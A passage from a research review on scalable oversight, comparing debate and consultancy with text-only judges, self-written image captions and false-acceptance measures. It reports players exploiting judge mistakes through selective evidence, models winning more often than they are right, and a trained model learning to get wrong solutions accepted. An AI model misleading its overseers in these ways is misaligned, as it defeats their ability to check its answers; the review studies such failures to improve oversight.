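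Consultancy is simpler here than in the experiments with language models, because the judge can't ask questions. The consultant names a class and shows the four cells that best support it. In debate, the first player names a class, and then it and an opponent choose two cells each. Either the first player chooses both of its cells first, or the players alternate one cell at a time. When the judge is frozen, the opponent tries to lower the judge's score for the first player's class and doesn't have to defend a class of its own.

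Four cells are enough in principle. If a selector knows what a full-image classifier would answer and picks the four cells that most favour that answer, the judge comes within 2.3 points of that classifier on every variant. Any larger shortfall therefore comes from the player's choice of cells rather than their number.

The post measures judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's top class is right, and selection accuracy, which is how often the class the player names is right. It treats selection accuracy as the main result because a developer would deploy the player's answers. The player names whichever class it can get the judge to score highest, and it gets no reward for being right.

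To vary how hard the player optimizes, the post uses quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2016. There are 58,905 ways to choose 4 cells out of 36. For each class $y$, the consultant ranks all of these sets by the judge's score $J(y \mid m)$, where $m$ is a set of cells, and keeps the $k$ best, $T_k(y)$. It then names

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \in T_k(y)} J(y \mid m)$$

and shows the judge a set drawn at random from $T_k(\hat{y})$. At $k = 1$ the consultant finds the most persuasive set in the whole image. At $k = 58{,}905$ it shows random cells and names the class that the judge favours on average over all sets, which the post calls zero capability.

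Intermediate settings limit how often a player can fool the judge. A player that draws from the top tenth of sets can show any given set at most ten times as often as chance would. If one set in a thousand fools the judge, this player shows such a set at most 1 per cent of the time, while a player at $k = 1$ might do so every time.

The judge in these runs was trained on random cells and then frozen. The first column of figures gives its accuracy on four random cells, and the other columns give selection accuracy. All figures are percentages.

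| Images | Four random cells | Zero-capability consultant | Full-strength consultant | Full-strength debate (four turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

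As the consultant grows more capable, accuracy falls on all six variants, by 3.1 points on MNIST and by 22.8 on whitened MNIST, even though the consultant never shows a false cell. At full strength, the judge's top class is always the one the consultant names, so the judge and the consultant are equally accurate. On whitened FashionMNIST, the judge is then right 50.6 per cent of the time, five points lower than if the cells had been picked blindly.

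The name "zero capability" is misleading, though, because such a consultant still queries the judge on every possible set of cells and averages the results. This is how a judge with 60.6 per cent accuracy on MNIST can support answers that are 93.5 per cent accurate. Averaging works here because random pieces of these images usually favour the true class. According to the post, random lines from a book would rarely help with a specific question, and random true sentences about a boat would rarely mention the umbrellas either.

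Judge accuracy, by contrast, first rises on five of the six variants as the consultant gets better at finding informative cells, and falls only when the consultant starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. It peaks 78 to 95 per cent of the way to full capability. I expect the same pattern with captions, so a test with a moderately capable model could show that the details it selects help the judge, and a test with a stronger model could then show the opposite.

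Debate's selection accuracy stays roughly flat as the players grow stronger. At full strength it is 4.8 to 22.9 points above the consultant's, but even at its best capability level, debate never beats the zero-capability consultant by more than 2.9 points. The opponent seems mainly to prevent damage. It chooses half of the cells, which keeps the first player away from the rare combinations that fool the judge, so the post describes it as a regularizer. A stronger opponent makes the named class slightly more reliable but the revealed cells harder to read. With each protocol at its best setting, consultancy gives higher judge accuracy on four of the six variants.

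### A judge that learns how players choose evidence

The frozen judge treats every set of cells as a random draw, which is a mistake when a player with a stake in the verdict chose the cells. The post therefore also describes judges trained on evidence that players have chosen. At each step, the players search a sample of 1,296 possible plays per image for the best one against the current judge, and training then updates the judge's parameters to favour the true class.

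On MNIST, a trained judge that never sees the consultant's claim reaches 95.79 per cent accuracy, compared with about 60.6 per cent on random cells. Most of that difference comes from the selection of cells, since the frozen judge reaches 90.4 per cent against a full-strength consultant. Training seems to matter more where the frozen judge is easy to exploit. On whitened FashionMNIST, accuracy under consultancy is 50.6 per cent with the frozen judge and 75.5 per cent with a trained judge that also reads the claim. This comparison is loose because the trained judge has a different network and its consultant searches only about 2 per cent of the possible sets.

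A trained judge may also learn to treat the choice of cells as a signal. There are 58,905 possible sets and only ten digits, so the judge could work out which digit the player is naming from the positions alone, whatever ink the cells contain. The post raises a similar doubt about its debates. With two turns, judges that could identify which player had revealed each cell scored 92.3 per cent, against 87.0 per cent for control judges that got the cells in shuffled order, but the higher-scoring judges may have used this information only to work out the first player's digit.

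That advantage almost disappears when the judge can read the claim. Judge accuracy and selection accuracy also become equal to within noise (94.42 per cent for consultancy on MNIST), which means the judge has essentially learned to accept whatever the player claims.

On whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant names the wrong class about a quarter of the time, while a classifier with the full image errs on 3 per cent, so the judge, which believes every claim, must have a false acceptance rate close to 100 per cent. The judge still influences which class the consultant names, because the consultant compares the judge's scores for many claims and cells before committing to one. If no cells make a false class look convincing, that class gets a low score and the consultant names another.

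The same could happen with captions. An overseer's approval during training might improve a model's answers considerably, yet she might still be unable to tell which of the finished model's answers are right.

Debate gives trained judges no clear benefit over consultancy. Among judges that read the claims, its largest lead in selection accuracy across MNIST and whitened FashionMNIST is 0.77 points, on whitened FashionMNIST. One scoring rule made the evidence useless because it let both players name the same digit at the outset, after which neither could gain from the choice of cells. Judges that could not see the claims fell to about 58 per cent on MNIST. The post's remedy is to have the opponent name its class only after all the cells are visible.

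Another failed design comes closest to a judge that accepts or rejects an answer. The judge learned to give a single number, its confidence that the player's claim was correct. Selection accuracy fell to about chance for ten of the thirteen judges, which ended between 9.8 and 10.3 per cent, and the best judge reached 20.4 per cent, although the judges' training loss fell steadily. The post concludes that a judge should learn to give a probability for every possible answer. Accuracy may have collapsed because, once most claims are false, a judge can lower its loss by giving every claim low confidence, and the player then gains nothing by naming the true class.

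### From cells to captions

All the trained judges learned from true labels. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters requires knowing the true answers, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge. The 2026 post acknowledges that its training does not simulate a realistic protocol; the purpose is to find out why debate works when it does. An overseer could train a judge of captions on photographs with known answers, but would have to assume that its skill carried over to images where nobody knows the answer.

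A language model that judges captions without such training is probably closer to the frozen judge. It learned from text that people mostly wrote for purposes other than persuading it, so it may mistake a selective caption for an ordinary description. The frozen-judge results are therefore more relevant, and they show that omission alone can do more harm as the player gets better at it. The size of the effect doesn't transfer to captions, because a small classifier given four cells has different weaknesses from a language model given a paragraph.

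Captions also lack two safeguards that the games provide. In the games, the player can't falsify the cells it shows. Irving and colleagues regard this as essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge also knows that the player saw the whole image and showed exactly four cells, whereas a judge of captions has to allow for details that the model could not make out.

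In one experiment in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the players attach one bit to each revealed cell, a little like a caption, and may use it however they like. The bits barely changed the judge's accuracy. On whitened FashionMNIST, it was 71.9 per cent with the bits and 71.7 without them in two-turn debate, and 72.5 with and 73.5 without in consultancy. In the debates, 70 to 87 per cent of the information in the first player's bits was about the class that player had already named, and less than 2 per cent of the information in any bit was about the true class beyond that claim. This is weak evidence about captions, because words, unlike these bits, have meanings before the game starts.

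The post also gives a more general reason to expect little from added arguments. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the cells, so arguments should mainly help judges with limited reasoning ability, and a text-only judge's main limitation is missing evidence.

Irving and colleagues also tried a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. They may say anything and draw rectangles on a blank canvas, and each may reveal one pixel of the photograph. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice can answer that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument narrows until they disagree about one pixel, which she reveals.

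The pixel rarely has to settle more than a dispute about one colour. If Alice lied about the colour, Bob could expose her by revealing the pixel, so when he doesn't, he in effect concedes the point. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, though they left formal experiments to later work. A judge of captions could get similar protection by looking at one small patch of the boat photograph, but only if an opponent knew which patch to ask for.

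## Experiments with judges that read the models' own captions

The players in the image games could hide parts of a picture but could not invent any. Adhikari and Lapata ran an experiment without that safeguard. The judge's only information about a picture is what vision-language models write about it, and each model writes in support of its own answer. The study is probably the most direct test so far of oversight through self-written captions.

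### Four small models and a larger blind judge

The debaters and consultants are Molmo-7B-O, Molmo-7B-D, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open models with about seven billion parameters each. The judge is a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It can only process text, but it is more than four times the size of any model it judges and may well reason better. Scalable oversight, by contrast, is mainly about overseers that are weaker than the models they oversee.

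The questions come from three benchmarks. MME has 2,374 yes-or-no questions, MMMU contributes 847 college-level multiple-choice questions, and MathVista contributes 540 more that require mathematical reasoning about pictures. For each of the six possible pairs of models, Adhikari and Lapata keep only the questions that the two models answered differently. This leaves about 8,700 debates, nearly half of them on MME. The consultancy matches use the same questions, and each model in the pair takes a turn as the only consultant.

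The models are much less accurate on the 670 questions the filter keeps, where their answers disagree, than on MME as a whole. Qwen2.5-VL answers 82.9 per cent of all MME questions correctly and Molmo-O 70.1 per cent, a difference of about 304 questions. That whole difference must come from these 670 questions. Exactly one model is right on each of them, so Qwen2.5-VL must be right on about 487 and Molmo-O on about 183, or 27 per cent. The judge has no access to these accuracies.

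### What the judge checks

Adhikari and Lapata give the judge a fixed procedure. It keeps only the premises that received full marks for relevance, acceptability and credibility, compares them with the same debater's caption and decides which answer is more likely. On multiple-choice questions, it may pick an answer that neither debater defended.

Comparing a model's argument with its own caption shows only whether the two are consistent. A model that misreads a picture the same way twice will pass, while one that writes a careless caption, looks again and then argues from what the picture actually shows may fail. The judge has both captions, but the procedure doesn't include comparing them.

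One of the credibility rules is hard to apply without seeing the image. Under this rule, a premise should score low if the debater took it from the written description instead of from the image. The judge can't see where a premise came from, and the only obvious clue is that it repeats the caption. Read strictly, the rules therefore penalize premises that restate the caption as well as those that contradict it, and favour premises that add something new, which the judge is least able to check.

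A debate in the appendix shows how difficult the judge's task can be. The picture is a map of hospital beds per million people, and the two Molmo models disagree about how New Jersey and Georgia compare. In the first round, one debater writes that Georgia is darker, that darker means more beds, and that Georgia therefore does not have the higher value. The other writes that New Jersey is darker. In the second round, the first debater calls New Jersey darker and the second calls it lighter, but each keeps its original answer. A judge could fairly mark both down for contradicting themselves, but that would not establish which state is darker.

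The judge doesn't always follow the procedure either. In the judgment about gray cars and minivans, one debater counts two gray cars and one minivan and concludes that there are fewer cars than minivans. The judge could have rejected this for its arithmetic alone, but it objects to other things, such as whether a tandem bicycle counts as a car. It gives the other debater 2 out of 3 for acceptability, then credits it with high scores "in all aspects" and rules in its favour.

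These examples suggest that a careful reader can often detect the errors of 7-billion-parameter models from the text alone, without seeing the image. A more capable model would probably write more consistent text, so this judge may be less accurate on stronger models.

### The judge's accuracy

Each row covers all of one model's matches against the other three, and all figures are percentages. "Own accuracy" is how often the model's original answer was right on those questions, and the other columns give the judge's accuracy.

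| Model | Own accuracy | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

The judge is more accurate than every model under both protocols, and debate beats consultancy in every row. The rows are not fully independent, however, because each debate counts towards the rows of both debaters. This helps explain why the last column hardly varies. Molmo-O gains 28.6 points largely because its opponents were right more often and the judge could side with them.

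It is fairer to compare the judge with simple rules that need no captions. Tossing a coin between the two debaters' answers would be right about 42 per cent of the time (the average of the first column), while the judge averages 59 per cent in debate. Always siding with Qwen2.5-VL, the best model, would be right in 55.0 per cent of its matches, only 5.5 points below the judge's 60.5 per cent. This advantage disappears when the models are very unequal. Adhikari and Lapata report that quality deteriorates under both protocols for Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME, where always siding with Qwen2.5-VL would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

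Debate's lead over consultancy shrinks in a similar way, from 12.8 points with Molmo-O as consultant to 0.6 with Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen2.5-VL figures are based on about 4,200 disagreements, so 0.6 points is within sampling error. An overseer who already knew which model was best could have used it as the only consultant and done almost as well as with debate.

The gains in consultancy also need careful interpretation, because a judge with no skill can appear to improve on a weak consultant. Molmo-O is right on about 39 per cent of all its MME disagreements, calculated as before. A judge that ignored Molmo-O and tossed a coin between yes and no would be right on 50 per cent.

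### Winning more often than being right

Adhikari and Lapata also compare each model's accuracy with its win rate, the share of matches in which the judge picks its answer. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it is right but argues too poorly to win. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL was deceptive in this sense. In debate, win rates were close to accuracy for most models. No model was evasive under either protocol.

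"Deceptive" does not imply intent here. A model that honestly misreads the map and convinces the judge raises its win rate as much as one that lies. Filtering for disagreements also inflates the measure. Molmo-O answers 70 per cent of MME questions correctly, so a judge that accepted 70 per cent of its answers would be well calibrated on the full benchmark. But on the disagreements alone, the same judge would make Molmo-O look highly deceptive.

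The contrast with debate is also partly arithmetic. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one debater is right and one wins, so if one debater wins more often than it is right, its opponent must win less often than it is right. The two consultancies on a question have no such constraint. A judge could accept "yes" from one consultant and "no" from the other, and a judge that accepted every answer would be right on exactly half of the MME matches.

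For oversight, the more useful number would be the false acceptance rate, which the study doesn't report. The accuracy figures set only a loose limit. If a consultant is right with probability $a$ and the judge with probability $A$, the judge's correct verdicts come from accepting right answers or rejecting wrong ones, so the false acceptance rate $f$ satisfies

$$f \le \frac{1-A}{1-a}.$$

In consultancy, this gives at most 77 per cent for Molmo-O and at most 89 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. The judge could therefore have accepted most of the wrong answers it was offered and still produced the accuracies in the table.

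### Does the argument help, or the second caption?

The debate judge reads two captions and two sets of arguments, while the consultancy judge reads one of each. Each model wrote roughly 440 tokens over the two rounds under either protocol, so the debate judge had about twice as much argument to read. Debate might help because the debaters expose each other's mistakes, or simply because a second model captioned the image. Neither the results nor the appendices include a test that separates these explanations, such as showing the judge both captions without any debate.

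*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study that does include such a comparison, gives reason for doubt. It also uses only questions on which two models disagree, in this case 620 very hard multiple-choice questions from science and other fields. One of the two models was right on each question. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker. In "double consultancy", each model argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both. The averages across all conditions are as follows.

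| What decides the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Coin toss between the two models' answers | 50.0 |
| Double consultancy | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Always trusting the stronger model | 64.6 |

Debate beats the 19.6 per cent that the judge scores alone, but it does no better than choosing at random between the two answers on offer. Double consultancy beats debate in eight of the twelve conditions. On average, then, these judges did worse when the models interacted, and any help they got came from having two separate accounts. The same may be true of the captions, although Jiang and colleagues' judges could read the whole question and lacked only the expertise to answer it.

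Disagreement resolution, the protocol Jiang and colleagues propose, lets the models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers. They reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then endorsed 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. More than a third of those answers were wrong. The judge had almost no effect, and accuracy depended on which model changed its answer. A text-only judge would have even less reason to object if two vision-language models misread a photograph in the same way.

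Adhikari and Lapata also leave out the judge's no-caption baseline. This matters most on MMMU, where they report that the debate judge adds significant value and all four vision-language models do poorly, scoring between 38.4 and 46.8 per cent. One of their sample questions asks how many molecules of saccharin someone could make from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A judge that can recall the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out without a caption or debaters that carbon and oxygen both limit the number to four. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model may be able to answer many such questions this way, and those answers would be counted in the table as gains from debate.

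### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then used the judge's verdicts to train vision-language models. The same 32-billion-parameter model turned each verdict into a short explanation, written as if it had seen the image, and a vision-language model learned to produce that explanation from the question and the image. They tested on each benchmark after training on explanations from the other two. Two of the four models in this experiment, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, had not taken part in the matches.

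The table gives accuracy over all three benchmarks together, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After consultancy explanations | After debate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 lost 5.6 points after training on consultancy, mainly because its MME accuracy fell from 69.1 to 59.3 per cent. The text is therefore wrong about this model when it states that explanations from both protocols improve on the original models. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledged in their May 2025 preprint that the consultancy explanations were not good enough to help LLaVA-1.5. The published version has the same figures for the model but omits the acknowledgement.

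Other losses are hard to see in the combined figures because MME supplies 63 per cent of the questions. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 70.3 to 58.5 per cent after training on consultancy. Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7 to 47.6 per cent with consultancy and to 53.0 per cent with debate, so the debate explanations did not help in every case either.

Debate still gives better results than consultancy for every model, with about half as many training examples. It is less clear that the judge's verdicts caused the gains. About 40 per cent of the debate verdicts were wrong, and the consultancy verdicts were wrong more often, yet LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL gained about seven points from training on either. The smaller models may have mostly learned to reason step by step from a larger model's text. One test would be to train them on explanations that the larger model wrote outside any debate or consultancy,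 and compare the results.

The models also had no incentive to change their captions during training, because they copied the judge's explanations and their reward did not depend on persuading it. The gains are therefore weak evidence of how the models would describe pictures if they were rewarded for persuading the judge.

### Quotations that a program can verify

The better-known successes of debate with an uninformed judge come from reading tasks, where the judge can be told whether a debater's quote appears in the source text. A caption can't offer that check. Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. Debaters quoted passages, and a program searched the article for each one and labelled it verified or unverified. All the participants knew what the labels meant.

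The labels rule out invented passages but not unrepresentative ones. On these reading tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

Much of this success may come from the quotations rather than the debating. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations and arguments together. They add that a quotation tool may be unrealistic when people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

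A program can check a quotation by searching the source text, but it can't check a caption against a photograph that way. Debaters in *Debate with Images* have to support their claims with concrete visual evidence, which is useful only if the judge can see it. Adhikari and Lapata suggest that future work give their judge partial access to the image.

Kenton and colleagues also used MMMU, but their judge saw every image, so their result there is not evidence about text-only judges. The judge and the debaters were all Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge did significantly worse with consultancy than with debate, and it did not do significantly better or worse with debate than when it answered alone.

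### Consultants that choose their own answer

In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use and to what Adhikari and Lapata did. The consultant chose the right answer on 88 per cent of questions in the reading tasks, 84 per cent in the tasks without an article and 71 per cent on MMMU.

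The consultant was equally convincing to the judge whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. This is close to the theoretical worst case, in which the judge learns nothing from the argument. Kenton and colleagues warn that training a model on the judge's approval could amplify the model's mistakes. They suspect that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average, which would make its errors harder to catch.

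In open debate, a second model argues against the chosen answer. Judges were then much better at noticing wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This trade-off can lower overall accuracy. When 88 per cent of answers are right, rejecting one per cent of the right answers cancels out the gain from catching about seven per cent of the wrong ones, and on the reading tasks open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. A developer might still prefer debate for training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

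In these experiments, cutting the number of debate rounds from three to one had no significant effect, nor did letting debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts. Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates on logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The judge had all the facts in these debates, so poor reasoning can lead a judge to the wrong answer even when no evidence is missing.

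### Weak judges in the studies of 2026

More recent experiments test when debate helps a weaker judge. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer offers a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

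Debate beat consultancy for three of the five combinations of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference for the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion without checking it.

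A critic that can see a photograph should easily meet the first condition, because it is better informed than a blind judge. Checking the critic's claims is harder, because the judge can only compare them with other text. Both conditions held or failed together in all five cases, so the experiment can't show whether a better-informed critic would be enough if the judge couldn't check its claims. It does suggest that a long exchange is unnecessary, because a single critique gave almost all of the benefit.

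People may be better than language models at judging claims they can't check. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners or "mirror life", then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

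This is one of the closer parallels to captions, since non-experts had to rely largely on what the debaters told them. The improvement is smaller than it sounds because the debate group began below 50 per cent, so participants who forgot their first opinion and guessed would have gained almost nine points. Participants could also use general knowledge about aircraft or biology, but general knowledge rarely helps a judge work out where someone in an image is holding an umbrella.

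Carro and colleagues found mixed results with language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall was not statistically significant. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, minority members with the right answer gave it up more often than members with the wrong answer corrected it.

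None of the debaters in these studies were trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the model was rewarded only for convincing the judge, it learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its own accuracy eventually fell. When a second copy of the model was rewarded for arguing against each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with this critic, 72.6 per cent without it and 77.3 per cent with rewards based on the true answers.

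That result depended on keeping the critic's objections short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the objections grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain its objections. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections even as the solver's accuracy rose.

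Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it could often test an objection independently, which a text-only judge of pictures cannot do. Strict word limits would also harm captions more than critiques of mathematics, because a shorter caption leaves out more of the picture.

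## Control comparisons: no caption, another writer's caption and the image itself

Adhikari and Lapata's results can't show what a caption contributes. To find out, an experimenter has to vary what the judge reads and keep the judge, the questions and the answers the same. There are six main conditions for the boat photograph.

| What the judge gets | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| Question only | How often the judge can work out the answer from the wording and general knowledge |
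| Question and answer | The no-caption baseline |
| Question, answer and a caption of another image, such as a street market | How the judge reacts to a description with no information about the boat |
| Question, answer and a self-written caption | How well the judge does with what an overseer would have in practice |
| Question, answer and an independent caption | How well it does when the describer has no stake in the answer |
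| Question, answer and the image | How well it does when it can look |

The gain from a caption $c$ is the judge's accuracy with it minus the no-caption baseline:

$$G = \text{accuracy}(q, a, c) - \text{accuracy}(q, a).$$

If a judge assesses 70 per cent of answers correctly without a caption and 76 per cent with one, the gain is six percentage points. The gain is negative if the judge is less accurate with the caption.

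A positive gain could have several causes. A self-written caption gives the judge information about the boat, but a paragraph of fluent text beside the answer may also make the judge more trusting, whatever the text describes. If a caption of a street market changes the verdicts in the same way, the details of the boat had no effect.

Comparing the model's caption with an independent one is informative only if the two captions are equally long and detailed and both writers had the same information. Otherwise, one caption may be better only because its writer is better at describing images. A useful extra condition is a caption that the overseen model writes without seeing the question. The model's visual ability is the same in both cases, so any difference from its usual caption comes from access to the question or the answer.

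A text-only language model can't judge the image condition, so an experimenter who wants to run all six conditions needs to use a vision-language model as the judge throughout and withhold the image in the first five. No published study seems to have run all six on captions written by the model being judged. The existing evidence covers one or two comparisons at a time, often on a related task.

### Why false acceptance needs its own figure

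Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 80 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 100 per cent. Another judge accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is also 80 per cent, but it accepts only 8 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 40 per cent.

Language models tend towards the first pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. Even the best judges recognised more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A judge with those two rates would judge about 82 of the 100 answers above correctly but accept 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

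A judge's two error rates also determine how good the overseen model appears to be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) writes $q_1$ for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ for the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average accept a share

$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of its answers. A judge that accepts everything therefore makes every model look perfect. Anyone who knows $q_1$ and $q_0$ can solve for $\theta$, but estimating them requires a sample of answers whose correctness is already known.

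Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, show how far accuracy and false acceptance can diverge. They gave 14 vision-language judges an image, a question and an answer, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini had written all the answers, 84 right and 96 wrong. In one condition the explanation was a justification the model wrote afterwards. In another it was the reasoning the model produced along with the answer, under instructions such as describing the image first, which makes it fairly similar to a self-written caption. The averages over all judges, in per cent, are as follows.

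| Judge sees the image and | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 57.6 | 23.3 | 58.3 |
| The answer and a plain justification | 70.3 | 12.6 | 56.6 |
| The answer and the model's reasoning | 71.4 | 11.7 | 56.4 |

Justifications hardly change the judges' accuracy, because they lead the judges to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If 80 per cent of the answers had been right, the same error rates would have raised accuracy from 70 per cent without a justification to 76 per cent with one. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would see only the gain, although the judge accepts more wrong answers and is still less accurate than a judge that accepts everything, which would score 80 per cent. Justifications also make the overseen model look more accurate. It is right 47 per cent of the time in this experiment,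 but the judges accept 67 per cent of its answers without justifications and 78 per cent with them.

Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its general willingness to accept. If the judge rejects a share $r_W$ of wrong answers and $r_R$ of right ones, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two quantities are

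$$d' = z(r_W) - z(r_R), \qquad k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(r_W) + z(r_R)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $k$ means the judge accepts more readily. Explanations lowered $k$ by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, with no clear change in $d'$. A caption that gives the judge useful information should raise $d'$. If a caption only lowers $k$, telling the judge to be more lenient would have had the same effect.

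Not every judge followed the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of wrong answers without explanations and slightly more with them. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more with explanations, but became more accepting on a second dataset. Because all these judges could check the explanation against the image, a supportive text may well influence a text-only judge more.

The experiment also included two controls similar to the street market caption. Generic filler text made judges slightly less willing to accept answers. An explanation from a different question made all 14 judges less willing and raised the share of right answers they rejected by 30.7 points. A caption of the wrong image is therefore not a neutral substitute for no caption. It will probably lower accuracy when most answers are right, and an experimenter who used it as the baseline would then overstate the value of the real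 caption.

Measuring the false acceptance rate takes more test answers than measuring accuracy, because only wrong answers count towards it. In a test of 500 answers, 80 per cent of them right, the margin of error on accuracy is about 3.5 points either way. The false acceptance rate is calculated from the 100 wrong answers, and if it is near 50 per cent, its margin of error is about ten points either way.

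### What a judge can know without looking

The no-caption baseline can be high because the answers to many questions about images are easy to guess. Researchers noticed this soon after they began building large collections of such questions in the mid-2010s. People ask about things that are in the image, and some answers are far more common than others, so a model could score well from the question's wording alone. Later collections tried to prevent this by pairing each question with images that have different answers, and MME's paired yes-or-no questions serve a similar purpose.

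Models can still answer many benchmark questions correctly without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models on six widely used benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy, with a range of 60 to 99 per cent across individual benchmarks. These ratios include lucky guesses. A model that scored 75 per cent on four-option questions with images, and guessed at random without them, would keep a third of its accuracy.

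Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and outscored the radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Since it had no X-rays to read, it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written.

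Training can raise a judge's baseline without teaching it anything about images. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested this on multimodal reward models, which score answers about images so developers can train other models on the scores. Text-only shortcuts gave high accuracy on data like the training data but generalised poorly to other data. A fair baseline for a judge trained with captions would be a second judge trained the same way without them. Both would need to be tested on unfamiliar questions.

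The baseline varies greatly with the kind of image. Ahmed and colleagues asked five models 4,751 questions with and without images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for seven of their ten question sets.

| Questions about | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9 | 84 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12 | 89 |
| Infographics | 34 | 88 |
| Chest radiographs (VQA-RAD) | 31 | 67 |
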